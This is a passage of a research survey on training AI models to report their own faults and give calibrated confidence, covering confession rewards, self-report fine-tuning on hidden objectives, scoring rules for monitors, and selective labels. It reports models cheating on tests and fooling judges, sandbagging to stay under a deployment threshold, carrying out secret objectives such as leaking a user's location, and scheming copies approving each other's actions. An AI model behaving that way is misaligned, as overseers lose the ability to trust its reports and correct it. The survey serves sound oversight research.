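The experiments used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in an agent's work over many hours is unknown. Researchers worry that a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own goals, might deliberately approve the harmful actions of its copies. The models in this study showed a similar pattern although they were very unlikely to be scheming, so leniency toward a model's own actions is poor evidence of scheming.

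### Confessions: a report with its own reward

Starting a new conversation doesn't remove the incentives created by training. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward has to combine correctness, style, safety and many other qualities, and an answer that successfully hides a fault may score better than one that admits it.

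OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that gives honesty a separate reward. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in the following way:

1. The model answers a request, and a grader rewards the answer as usual.
2. A system message, which comes from the operator and not the user, asks for a confession about the answer.
3. The model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, both stated and implied. It assesses whether the answer followed each one, and lists any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.
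4. A separate judge model rewards the confession only for being complete and accurate.
5. Training applies the confession's reward to the confession alone, so it never changes the reward for the answer.

Suppose the model cheats on a coding test and earns a reward of 1. If a single grader read the answer and the confession together, the model could lose that reward by admitting it cheated. With separate rewards, the model keeps its reward of 1 and also earns the full reward for an honest confession.

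The judge can still be fooled, so the method also needs a reason for the model not to cheat on the confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the reward. Let a be the probability that the judge accepts a true admission, and b the probability that it accepts a false denial. If both earn the same reward when the judge accepts them, admitting the fault is the better choice whenever

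a > b.

In their example, an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more reward for the answer. A false denial in the confession might also succeed 50% of the time. But a true admission should have a much better chance, because the model can show exactly how the trick worked. Checking one specific fault is also easier for the judge than searching the whole answer.

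OpenAI tested this argument with a judge that was bad at counting words. The task was to write text whose sentences had set lengths, such as 12 words and then 18. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. As training continued, the judge caught fewer of the bad answers. The same judge also graded the confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures.

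This is good evidence that a judge doesn't have to be reliable for confessions to work. But the fault was unusually easy to demonstrate. Once the confession points to a sentence with the wrong number of words, even a poor judge has a good chance of confirming it.

### How often confessions miss a fault

Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. The share of failures that the confessions missed is therefore higher, and depends on how often the model failed. We calculated some possibilities, assuming for simplicity that the model never confessed to a fault it hadn't committed:

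| Answers that broke instructions | Failures that the model did not confess | Failures among answers with a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 4.7% |
| 25% | 18% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 9% | 8.1% |

The tests were designed to provoke failures, so the lower rows are probably more accurate for most of them. The 4.4% shouldn't be applied to ordinary use, as the first row shows. If only a tenth of answers were bad, the same figure would mean that a clean report lowered the risk only from 10% to 4.7%.

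According to OpenAI, almost all of the misses came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. A reward for honesty can't do much about such cases, because the model doesn't know about the fault. The confessions also gave verdicts about instructions, not probabilities, so an operator who wanted to use them as confidence reports would have to ask for a number and check its calibration separately.

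Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had done nothing wrong, training changed little because most reports were already correct. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to report that it had broken an instruction and less likely to report only that it was unsure. This is useful, but it may reflect more thorough checking as much as greater honesty. If most failures to confess come from confusion, the training had little deliberate concealment to remove.

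Results appeared to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. This gave the model a reason to sandbag, or underperform on purpose. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but left out the more alarming fact that it had done so to stay under the limit.

Confessions also use the format in which Khullar and colleagues found the bias, since the model assesses an answer from its own previous turn. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in this because the model has access to its internal activations from when it wrote the answer, including any reasoning it never put into words. They had not yet tested whether confessions about a model's own answers are more accurate than confessions about another model's. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that, without special training, the bias could outweigh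 the benefit of this access.

An operator can also look for faults in the model's chain of thought. In the comparison by Barak and colleagues, monitors that read confessions often did worse than monitors that read the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some cases. Many of these tests measured whether a hint had influenced the answer, which a confession about broken instructions may not cover. More generally, a chain of thought can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in the confession format.

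The case for confessions is stronger if chains of thought become less informative. OpenAI found that confessions still worked when the model wrote no chain of thought. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

### Training models to admit hidden objectives

The tests of confessions do not show whether a model would admit something it has been told to hide. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) studied this in *Spilling the Beans* using a much simpler method, which they call self-report fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gave a false answer. A user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model learned to reply honestly.

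The researchers next gave the model tasks that lasted 20 to 150 turns, each with a hidden objective in the system prompt and an order to keep it secret. In one task, an agent had to organize a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside address indefinitely. In another, it had to book only American Airlines flights, even though those flights cost far more. After each task, an interrogator asked whether the model had goals beyond helping the user.

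The original model always denied having a hidden objective, so its F1 score for detection was 0. The trained model scored 0.98 and falsely admitted to a hidden objective in at most 1% of the cases where it had none. Under further questioning, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. The training only helped expose the hidden objectives and didn't stop the model from carrying them out.

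Admitting errors about school facts carries over surprisingly far, and other versions of the training help explain why. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers trained the model to admit false answers without also training it to produce them. The original GPT-4.1 already admitted such errors, so there was probably little dishonesty to correct.

Another experiment used very hard questions that the model always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer, which Li and colleagues took to be what the model believed. When they trained the model to reject that answer and accept the correct one, most of its honesty about hidden objectives disappeared. When they trained it to affirm the wrong answer instead, much of that honesty returned. Training seems to encourage honest reports when its labels match the model's own estimate, even if that estimate is wrong.

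The results have important limits. The hidden objectives were written in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat them. It might be much harder for a model to describe an objective it learned in training. Honest admissions also required the model to disobey the system prompt, and the training had made it somewhat less obedient in general. When a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, the model followed the system prompt 61% of the time after training, down from 72%.

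The method also makes the model's ordinary answers less accurate. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested models on factual questions that GPT-4.1 could answer correctly. A model trained on false answers that it would never have given on its own got 48% of the questions wrong. A second model, trained on its own mistakes, got 11% wrong, close to the original model's error rate, but its honesty no longer carried over well. In one test, the prompt told the model to defend an answer and conceal any mistake in it. The first model admitted wrong answers 48 percentage points more often than it disowned right ones. For the second, the difference was only 5 points, no better than without training.

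An operator can avoid the damage by leaving the working model unchanged and questioning a separately trained copy. Li and colleagues tried this by giving the trained copy the original model's transcripts. Detection became slightly worse and the copy revealed fewer details, but the copy still did far better than the original. It was also easier to mislead with a decoy, an innocent objective that the prompt offered as a cover story. *Split Personality Training* (2026) similarly puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of added weights, and switches the adapter off while the model writes its main answer, so training the reporter can't change the answers.

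### Reporting the truth or predicting the reviewer

All of these methods need a judge, human or automated, to decide which reports to reward. The main objection is that when the judge can't see a fault, training may teach the model to predict what a human reviewer would say instead of reporting what it has detected itself. Researchers call the task of drawing out the model's own knowledge *eliciting latent knowledge*.

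A standard illustration is an AI system that guards a diamond. People watch the diamond through a camera, and a thief can steal it and tape a photograph of it over the lens. Suppose that developers train the system to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?", and that people label the answers after watching the video. Two ways of answering would earn these rewards:

| Situation | Reporting the truth | Predicting what people would say |
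|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there and visible | rewarded | rewarded |
| The diamond is gone and its stand is visibly empty | rewarded | rewarded |
| The diamond is gone but a photograph covers the lens | penalized | rewarded |

The two strategies look the same when people can see what happened, but the labels favor prediction when people can't. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help, because the errors all go in the same direction and so don't average out.

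A proper scoring rule can't solve this problem either. Suppose a monitor estimates a 90% chance that a patch contains a hidden vulnerability but only a 5% chance that a reviewer will find it, and the reviewer's verdict is used as the label. If the monitor reports 0.05, its expected Brier penalty is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. If it reports 0.90, the penalty rises by (0.90 − 0.05)² to about 0.77. The score therefore rewards the monitor for reporting a 5% risk when its own estimate is 90%, and its reports would look perfectly calibrated against the reviewer's labels.

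Barak and colleagues reply that confessing is easier than lying. The judge doesn't have to find the fault, because a true admission points to it and supplies the evidence. They also argue that the worse and more deliberate the misbehavior is, the easier it should be for the model to prove.

Confession training rewards honesty only when a > b, where a is the chance that the judge accepts a true admission and b is the chance that it accepts a false denial. If a model deleted a failing test, the judge can check the admission against the files, so a is close to 1. The judge might also check a denial against the files, so b is lower. The condition can fail for a subtle weakness in a long piece of research. The judge may have only a 1% chance of finding the weakness without help, so b is 0.99. The explanation may be so complex that the judge wrongly rejects it 5% of the time, so a is 0.95. The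 model then gets more reward by staying silent, or by admitting a few trivial faults so that the report looks complete.

The reply is therefore convincing for cheating that the model can demonstrate, such as a check that it never ran. Developers often see this kind of failure today, so confessions could be very useful. The reply is much weaker for faults that a judge can neither find nor confirm. It would apply to more faults if the judge were stronger and had more time and access to the agent's records, because the judge would then catch more denials and understand more admissions.

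*Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training against lie detectors could produce either honesty or better evasion. One condition for honesty was that the detector caught a large share of lies. The belief experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that a judge could also reduce honesty by repeatedly rejecting admissions that match the model's own estimate. This would train the model against what it believes, and in their experiment such training removed most of the honesty.

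Developers could plant subtle faults themselves, so that they know the right answer, and reward the model for admitting them. This works only if the honesty carries over to faults that nobody planted. Anthropic tested similar transfer by training models to say whether they had just lied. For the kinds of lie used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. For other kinds it was only about 0.70 to 0.75, and simply asking a larger model often worked better than the training. Li and colleagues achieved near-perfect detection, but their result doesn't show whether honesty carries over to unplanted faults, because anyone who read the system prompt could have confirmed the hidden objective.

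To test whether a report reveals more than a reviewer could find, researchers need to know what the model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, show that many models trained to lie don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. When a lie detector fails on such a model, it may have missed a lie, or the model may not have been lying. They built 13 reasoning models whose hidden beliefs they could verify in the chain of thought. Models like these would allow a more direct test of confessions, in which the judge can't see the evidence of the fault.

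## Training for calibrated confidence: the Brier-score reward

Confession training rewards a model for accurately reporting its faults. Developers can similarly use a scoring rule to reward a model for stating accurate probabilities, and several groups have added such a rule to the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason. Most of this work trains a model to state how likely its own answer is to be correct, so developers need to make some changes before applying it to monitors.

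### Why rewarding only correct answers produces overconfidence

A reasoning model usually gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance gets no more than a mistake does. The reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so training never corrects it.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the result with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, then asked how confident it was in each answer. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because the model was right more often. Its Brier score after training was also 0.37, the same as its error rate, as happens when a model claims certainty every time. On six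 other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

### Adding the Brier score to the reward

The remedy that Damani and colleagues propose is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It works as follows:

1. The model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. It discusses what could be wrong with the answer and states a confidence c between 0 and 1.
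3. A program checks the answer against the reference answer.
4. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between c and that result.

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the true probability that the answer is correct. By the earlier algebra for the Brier score, the expected penalty is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The expected reward is therefore

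p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p)

= p² − (c − p)².

As before, the best report is the true probability p, which here earns p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. This is the theorem behind RLCR, and it means the extra term gives the model no reason to choose a worse answer.

The Brier-score reward changes how much the model gains from improving. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the usual reward but only 0.0075 to the Brier-score reward. Raising it from 85% to 90% still adds 0.05 to the usual reward but adds 0.0875 to the Brier-score reward. The incentive to find better answers is therefore weaker on hard questions and stronger on easy ones.

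The reward for correctness is essential because, without it, an honest report earns −p(1 − p). This is highest when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, and a certainly wrong answer is much easier to produce. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier term alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which gave it a perfect Brier score with zero accuracy.

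### Why the logarithmic score can fail

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but replacing the Brier term with it breaks the second half of the theorem. An honest report now earns, on average,

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| Chance that the answer is correct | Expected reward with Brier term | Expected reward with logarithmic term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.31 |
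| 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

If the model gives an answer it knows is wrong and states a confidence of 0, its reward is 0. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct gets about −0.19 on average. The model gets a higher expected reward by deliberately answering wrong whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

Suppose a developer raises the reward for a correct answer from 1 to a larger number λ. Damani and colleagues show that accuracy remains worthwhile at every reported confidence p only if the penalty for a correct answer never exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by more than λ. For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no λ is large enough. If the developer restricts reports to a range such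 as 0.001 to 0.999, the difference is at most about 6.9, and a reward of 7 would be enough.

Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic and Brier terms on a small prediction game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1, which was never correct, with a confidence of 0. With the logarithmic term, the model gave this answer almost every time and its accuracy fell to zero. With the Brier term, it made real predictions, with 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02.

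Training with the logarithmic term does not always cause this collapse. On HotpotQA, the model trained with it reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, both slightly worse than the Brier version's results. The prompt in the game had pointed out the loophole, whereas the HotpotQA model would have had to find it on its own.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

For the main experiments, Damani and colleagues used 20,000 HotpotQA questions and removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question, to vary the model's uncertainty. They trained a second model on 15,000 mathematics problems. They kept only problems with numerical answers, because errors in automatic marking can make training unstable.

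They also compared RLCR with a more expensive method, in which a second model of the same size reads the first model's solution and estimates the probability that it is correct. The table shows the version of this classifier trained with the logarithmic score:

| Trained on | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
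| HotpotQA | Separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Separate classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

On questions like those in training, RLCR removed most of the miscalibration with almost no loss of accuracy. It was less successful at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, while always stating 62.1% confidence would have scored 0.235, so varying its confidence between questions improved the score by only about a tenth.

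An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is less than half the figure for correctness-only training, but it is still large. An operator can't assume that answers such a model reports with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The benefit also varies with the starting model. With Qwen3-8B, a newer model, RLCR lowered ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the instruction to discuss uncertainty. When the RLCR model was told to skip that discussion, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its replies became less than half as long. When the correctness-only model was asked to discuss its uncertainty, its ECE was still 0.34. A monitor that has to reply before an action runs could therefore keep much of the benefit while writing less.

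### When the stated confidence does not move

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, had much less success with this kind of reward. They tried several configurations on Qwen3-14B with trivia questions from TriviaQA. In the longest run (437 training steps), average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. They had tuned these runs only lightly, so the result shows that RLCR can be hard to get working but doesn't establish that it fails on this model.

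The training algorithm may be one reason. Both groups used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If every sampled answer states a confidence of about 0.9, there is little difference in confidence for training to reinforce. Lowering the confidence in a wrong answer from 0.93 to 0.90 raises the reward by about 0.05, while replacing the wrong answer with a correct one raises it by 1.8.

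A model that has already learned to sound certain may be a poor starting point for calibration training. RLCR started from a model that had not yet been trained for correctness, and its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.69. When Damani and colleagues instead started from the correctness-trained model and rewarded only its discussion and stated confidence, AUROC was only 0.53.

Other researchers have tried to address the same bottleneck. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning on confidence. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, report that confidence sampled as text tends to collapse to a few values. They read confidence directly from the probabilities of two special tokens, so that each labeled answer gives both the direction and the size of the correction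 to the model's estimate.

Xi and colleagues took a different route and trained the model to state what a linear probe had read from its activations:

1. They fitted a probe to labeled TriviaQA answers. It reads the model's activations just before the answer and estimates the chance that the answer will be correct.
2. The model wrote 20 answers to each of 15,000 questions, and the probe scored them.
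3. A program replaced the confidence that the model had stated with the probe's estimate, both in the reasoning and at the end.
4. Another model discarded texts whose wording no longer fitted the number, such as "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35.
5. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 10,000 of the remaining texts.

This method reached an ECE of 0.031 on TriviaQA when it started from the same model as the unsuccessful reinforcement learning. A version that started from the base model, before instruction training, reached a slightly better 0.024. On three unfamiliar sets of factual questions, it lowered the average ECE from 0.542 to 0.113. The finished model outputs its confidence as ordinary text, so an operator doesn't need access to its activations.

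Xi and colleagues also trained a model to state the share of its 20 answers to each question that had been correct. This share estimated the model's ability more accurately than the probe's reading did, but surprisingly, the resulting model had an ECE of 0.227 on unfamiliar questions, twice that of the model trained on the probe's readings. They suggest that a model can learn to report what its activations already encode but can only memorize the rest. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' experiments on hidden objectives, honesty carried over best when the training labels matched the model's own beliefs.

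The method can't correct a mistake that the activations don't reveal. When Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question however the options were ordered, every measure of its confidence stayed high, and the probe's score still averaged 0.67. The probability scale is also specific to the kind of task. On mathematics, the TriviaQA probe ranked answers well (AUROC 0.86) but was poorly calibrated (ECE 0.40).

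Training only the final number can also leave it inconsistent with a confidence stated earlier in the reply. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains only this number, using a version of the Brier score that applies to the probabilities of the number tokens. In Xi and colleagues' comparison, it was better than their method at ranking unfamiliar answers and almost as well calibrated. But some replies also stated a confidence during the reasoning, and in 28% of these the final number differed from that confidence by more than 20 points, so a reader would not know which number to believe.

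### Confidence in the reasoning as well as the answer

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, keep the RLCR reward and also ask the model for its confidence that its reasoning is sound. After a wrong answer, they subtract 0.15 times the square of this reasoning confidence. After a correct answer, they subtract 0.4 times the squared difference between it and the model's confidence in its answer. They aim to make high confidence in an answer worthwhile only when the reasoning also seems sound.

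They trained models on mathematics and tested them on six unfamiliar sets of questions:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

The lower ECE is useful, but the smaller model's confidence reports contained almost no information about which answers were wrong. When Lee and Lee shuffled the reports at random among the model's answers, the Brier score on unfamiliar tasks rose only from 0.26 to 0.27. Correctness-only training had scored 0.50, so nearly all of the improvement came from reporting lower confidence overall, which suits a model that is right less than half the time.

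The extra penalties also make the reward no longer exactly proper. If the model can choose both numbers freely, it maximizes its expected reward by reporting about 0.47 for an answer with a 50% chance of being correct. This error is small and offsets some of the usual overconfidence, but larger penalties of this kind would train the model to understate its confidence.

The same experiments cast some doubt on the claim that RLCR doesn't reduce accuracy. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, correctness-only training reached 59.5% on mathematics, RL-ARC 56.7% and RLCR 52.1%. The theorem describes the best possible behavior and doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. The weak incentive on hard questions may partly explain the lower accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) separates reasoning training from confidence training, so that the confidence reward is less likely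 to interfere with the answers.

### Scoring a monitor that does not choose the answer

A monitor that estimates the probability of harm from another system's action can't make the action more or less harmful to get an easier case, as a model can by deliberately answering a question wrong. The developer can therefore drop the reward for correctness and use any strictly proper score, including the logarithmic one. This assumes that the developer gets a label whatever the monitor reports, which is not true if a high report stops the action.

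A monitor that gives a yes-or-no verdict and its confidence in that verdict is also fairly safe. If it is sure that "harmful" is wrong, it can get a higher reward by answering "harmless" with high confidence. The escape is possible only if the monitor can give an invalid verdict with a confidence of 0, so the developer should make invalid replies score lower than the worst valid one.

Forecasting is a good test because a forecaster can't choose the event either. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on 965 others, varying only the scoring rule. Two of their rules come from the beta family, which lets a developer choose the range of probabilities where errors are penalized most.

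| Reward | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.110 | 0.186 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 | 0.751 |
| Logarithmic | 0.043 | 0.165 | 0.741 |
| Beta, emphasis on low probabilities | 0.045 | 0.168 | 0.737 |
| Beta, emphasis near 50% | 0.095 | 0.173 | 0.737 |

The logarithmic score worked well here and gave the lowest ECE. All these rules give the best expected score to the same report, but they produced different forecasters because limited training corrects the errors each rule penalizes most and leaves others. The small differences between the Brier and logarithmic versions varied between training runs. The last version's poor calibration is a more useful warning, since a rule that concentrates on probabilities near 50% would suit most monitors badly.

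Some researchers have used similar methods to train models that judge other models' answers. One is the separate classifier that Damani and colleagues tested, which matched or beat RLCR on familiar mathematics but did worse on unfamiliar tasks. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a verifier that reads a question and two candidate answers, reasons about them, and rates each from 0 to 10. The reward is the logarithmic score of these ratings after they are rescaled to probabilities.

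Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, examined what happens to a judge when the model it judges keeps changing. Their judge reads a solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. They calibrated it once, using Platt scaling on 1,024 labeled answers from other models, then used its probabilities as the reward for training a small model on mathematics. Over 25,600 answers from that training, the judge's ECE was 0.074. A judge with the same underlying model and calibration, but using ordinary token probabilities, had an ECE of 0.141.

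The small model's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about as much as when it was trained with the real answer key, and the researchers saw no sign that it had learned to fool the judge. But the training lasted only 100 steps, so it was a mild test of whether a model would learn to find the judge's weaknesses. When the researchers trained only on problems that the small model usually failed, the judge gave its answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct.

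All these judges graded answers to questions, mostly in mathematics. A harmful action by an agent is different because it may be designed to look harmless. The closest case in these experiments is the consistent wrong answer that Xi and colleagues' probe failed to detect. A scoring rule can't help with such cases unless the training data include labeled examples of them.

### Rare harm and imperfect labels

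Suppose again that 100 of an agent's 10,000 daily actions are harmful. A monitor that labels every action harmless with 99% confidence gets an average RLCR reward of 0.980, while the graded monitor, which finds 60 of the harmful actions, gets 0.989. Scoring the probability of harm directly removes the large constant reward for labeling actions harmless, but harmful examples are still scarce. A batch of 32 randomly chosen actions, the number the forecasting experiment used per step, has a 72% chance of containing no harmful ones, in which case every example pushes the monitor's reported probability of harm toward zero.

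A developer can train on a mixture in which half of the actions are harmful and correct the reports afterward. The correction multiplies the reported odds of harm by the ratio of the real odds to the training odds, which is 1/99 if 1% of real actions are harmful. A report of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 1 to 11, or a probability of 0.083. This works only if the harmful and harmless actions in training each resemble the real ones.

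The correction also magnifies small errors near certainty. A report of 0.99 becomes 0.50, and a report of 0.999 becomes 0.91. The Brier score barely penalizes such errors, so the logarithmic score is probably the better choice for a monitor trained this way, despite its sensitivity to wrong labels.

Labeling takes a lot of work because someone has to investigate each action. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes a way to use fewer labels. The researchers first trained models to predict how often their own sampled answers to a question would agree, which requires no labels, and then corrected these predictions with 1,000 labeled questions. This achieved about 98% of the performance they got from more than 560,000 labels. A monitor could learn from the consistency of its own verdicts in the same way, but 1,000 randomly chosen actions would contain only about 10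 harmful ones, so the developer would still have to find or create more.

Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when harm is rare. If 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and reviewers label all of those correctly but wrongly label 1% of the harmless ones as harmful, they produce 99 false labels alongside the 100 true ones. Training with a proper score teaches the monitor to predict these labels, including the false ones. For an action with a 0.002 chance of harm, the report with the best expected score becomes 0.012, six times too high. The developer can correct for false labels if the reviewers' error rate is known, but small errors in that rate have a large effect. Using 0.8% instead of the true 1% would give a corrected probability of 0.004, still twice the true risk.

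## Outputs that nobody reviews: missing labels and random audits

Mistaken labels distort a monitor's training, but most of its reports never get a label. Recalibration and scoring rules both need labels, and the monitor's own decisions often determine which cases get them.

### How a monitor's decisions remove the evidence against it

In the running example, the graded monitor blocks 80 actions, 20 of them harmless, and allows 9,920, 40 of them harmful. If the system discards blocked actions and harm from allowed actions comes to light later, the operator finds out about the 40 misses but never learns that 20 of the blocked actions were harmless. If staff instead review only the actions the monitor flags, which here are the 80 it blocks, they find the 20 false alarms, but nobody sees the 40 harmful actions it allowed.

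| | Blocked actions discarded | Only flagged actions reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled actions | 9,920 | 80 |
| Harmful actions among them | 40 | 60 |
| ECE on labeled actions | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC on labeled actions | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The ECE is zero in both columns because the graded monitor is calibrated, but a much worse monitor could produce the same records. The first operator's data would be the same if all 80 blocked actions were harmless, and the second operator's would be the same if 500 of the allowed actions were harmful.

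AUROC is misleading in the opposite direction, because its true value is 0.90. The first operator discarded the cases that the monitor separated best. The second has only cases with the same report, so every comparison is a tie.

### Selective labels

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a term from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). The paper's main example is bail. A judge releases some defendants and detains others, partly by predicting who will fail to return to court. Only released defendants can fail to return, so court records can't show how many of the detained would have come back.

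D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty at a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed whether a model was right when it was stricter than the loan officers, but when it was more lenient, no loan had been made, so no record existed. Similarly, when an operator tests a new monitor on old logs, the logs may show how much more harm it would have stopped, but not whether the old blocks it would have lifted were false alarms.

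Missing labels become wrong ones if an operator records every unreviewed action as harmless. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, studied a similar problem in medical data, where patients who were never tested are counted as healthy. With such records, the 9,920 allowed actions would appear to contain no harm, although the monitor's reports implied 40 harmful ones. The monitor would appear to overestimate risk, and recalibrating it on these records would lower its reports of 0.002 and 0.05 to zero.

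Retraining can make an error permanent. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, analyzed a cheap predictor that acts as a gate for an expensive model. The predictor estimates how useful each possible task would be, the expensive model carries out only those that score above a threshold, and the results retrain the predictor. The aim is to save computing power, not to prevent harm, but the gate has the same problem as a monitor that blocks actions. If e(i) is the chance that task i gets through, then

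share of task i in the training data ∝ share of task i among all candidates × e(i).

A type of task that wrongly scores below the threshold has e(i) = 0, so it never appears in the training data and nothing corrects its score. A monitor could likewise learn to block every command that deletes temporary files. If the system discarded the blocked commands, retraining would never include an example of a harmless deletion.

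### A calibrated model that looks miscalibrated

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated several ways in which labels can go missing. They generated 10,000 cases at a time from a known formula and gave a hypothetical clinical model that same formula, so its probabilities were exactly right. They then hid some of the labels and measured the model's performance on the rest:

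| Labels that remain | AUROC (true value 0.84) | Apparent calibration |
|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.84 | correct |
| Mostly hard cases | 0.68 | correct |
| Mostly easy cases | 0.91 | correct |
| All negative cases, half of the positive ones | 0.84 | risk seems overstated |
| All positive cases, half of the negative ones | 0.84 | risk seems understated |

In the second and third rows, the chance that a case is labeled depends only on information the model has. A monitor that blocks everything above a threshold causes labels to go missing in this way. Among cases that look the same to the model, the labeled ones are typical of the rest, so the missing labels don't affect calibration. AUROC does change, because the mix of easy and hard cases changes.

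The last two rows are different because the label affects whether anyone records it. Among 100 patients who each have a 75% risk, on average 75 have the condition and 25 do not. If half of the positive results go missing, the records contain 37.5 positive and 25 negative cases. Only 60% of the recorded cases are then positive, so the correct report of 75% looks too high.

The same thing could happen to a monitor if staff reviewed a blocked action only when its user appealed. Suppose a monitor blocks 80 actions and correctly gives each a 0.75 probability of harm, so 60 are harmful and 20 are false alarms. If users appeal 15 of the false alarms and 5 of the correct blocks, only a quarter of the reviewed actions are harmful. An operator who recalibrated the monitor on those appeals would make its calibration much worse.

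Corbin and colleagues also tested three models on real hospital records. The models predicted whether a laboratory test would give an abnormal result, so that an alert could advise doctors not to order tests with predictable results. If doctors follow these alerts, the cases that are easiest to predict no longer get test results. In a simulated deployment, AUROC on the remaining cases was up to 20% below its true value. The researchers warn that a hospital could mistake this for a decline in performance and withdraw a working model.

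### Random audits and inverse weighting

The most direct remedy is a random audit. After the monitor reports, a random draw decides whether a person reviews the case. Because the operator sets the probability of review, they know it exactly and can use it to correct for unreviewed cases.

Let L be the monitor's penalty on a case, such as its Brier penalty, and let e be the chance of review. If a person reviews the case, the operator counts a penalty of L/e. Otherwise the operator counts zero. The expected result is

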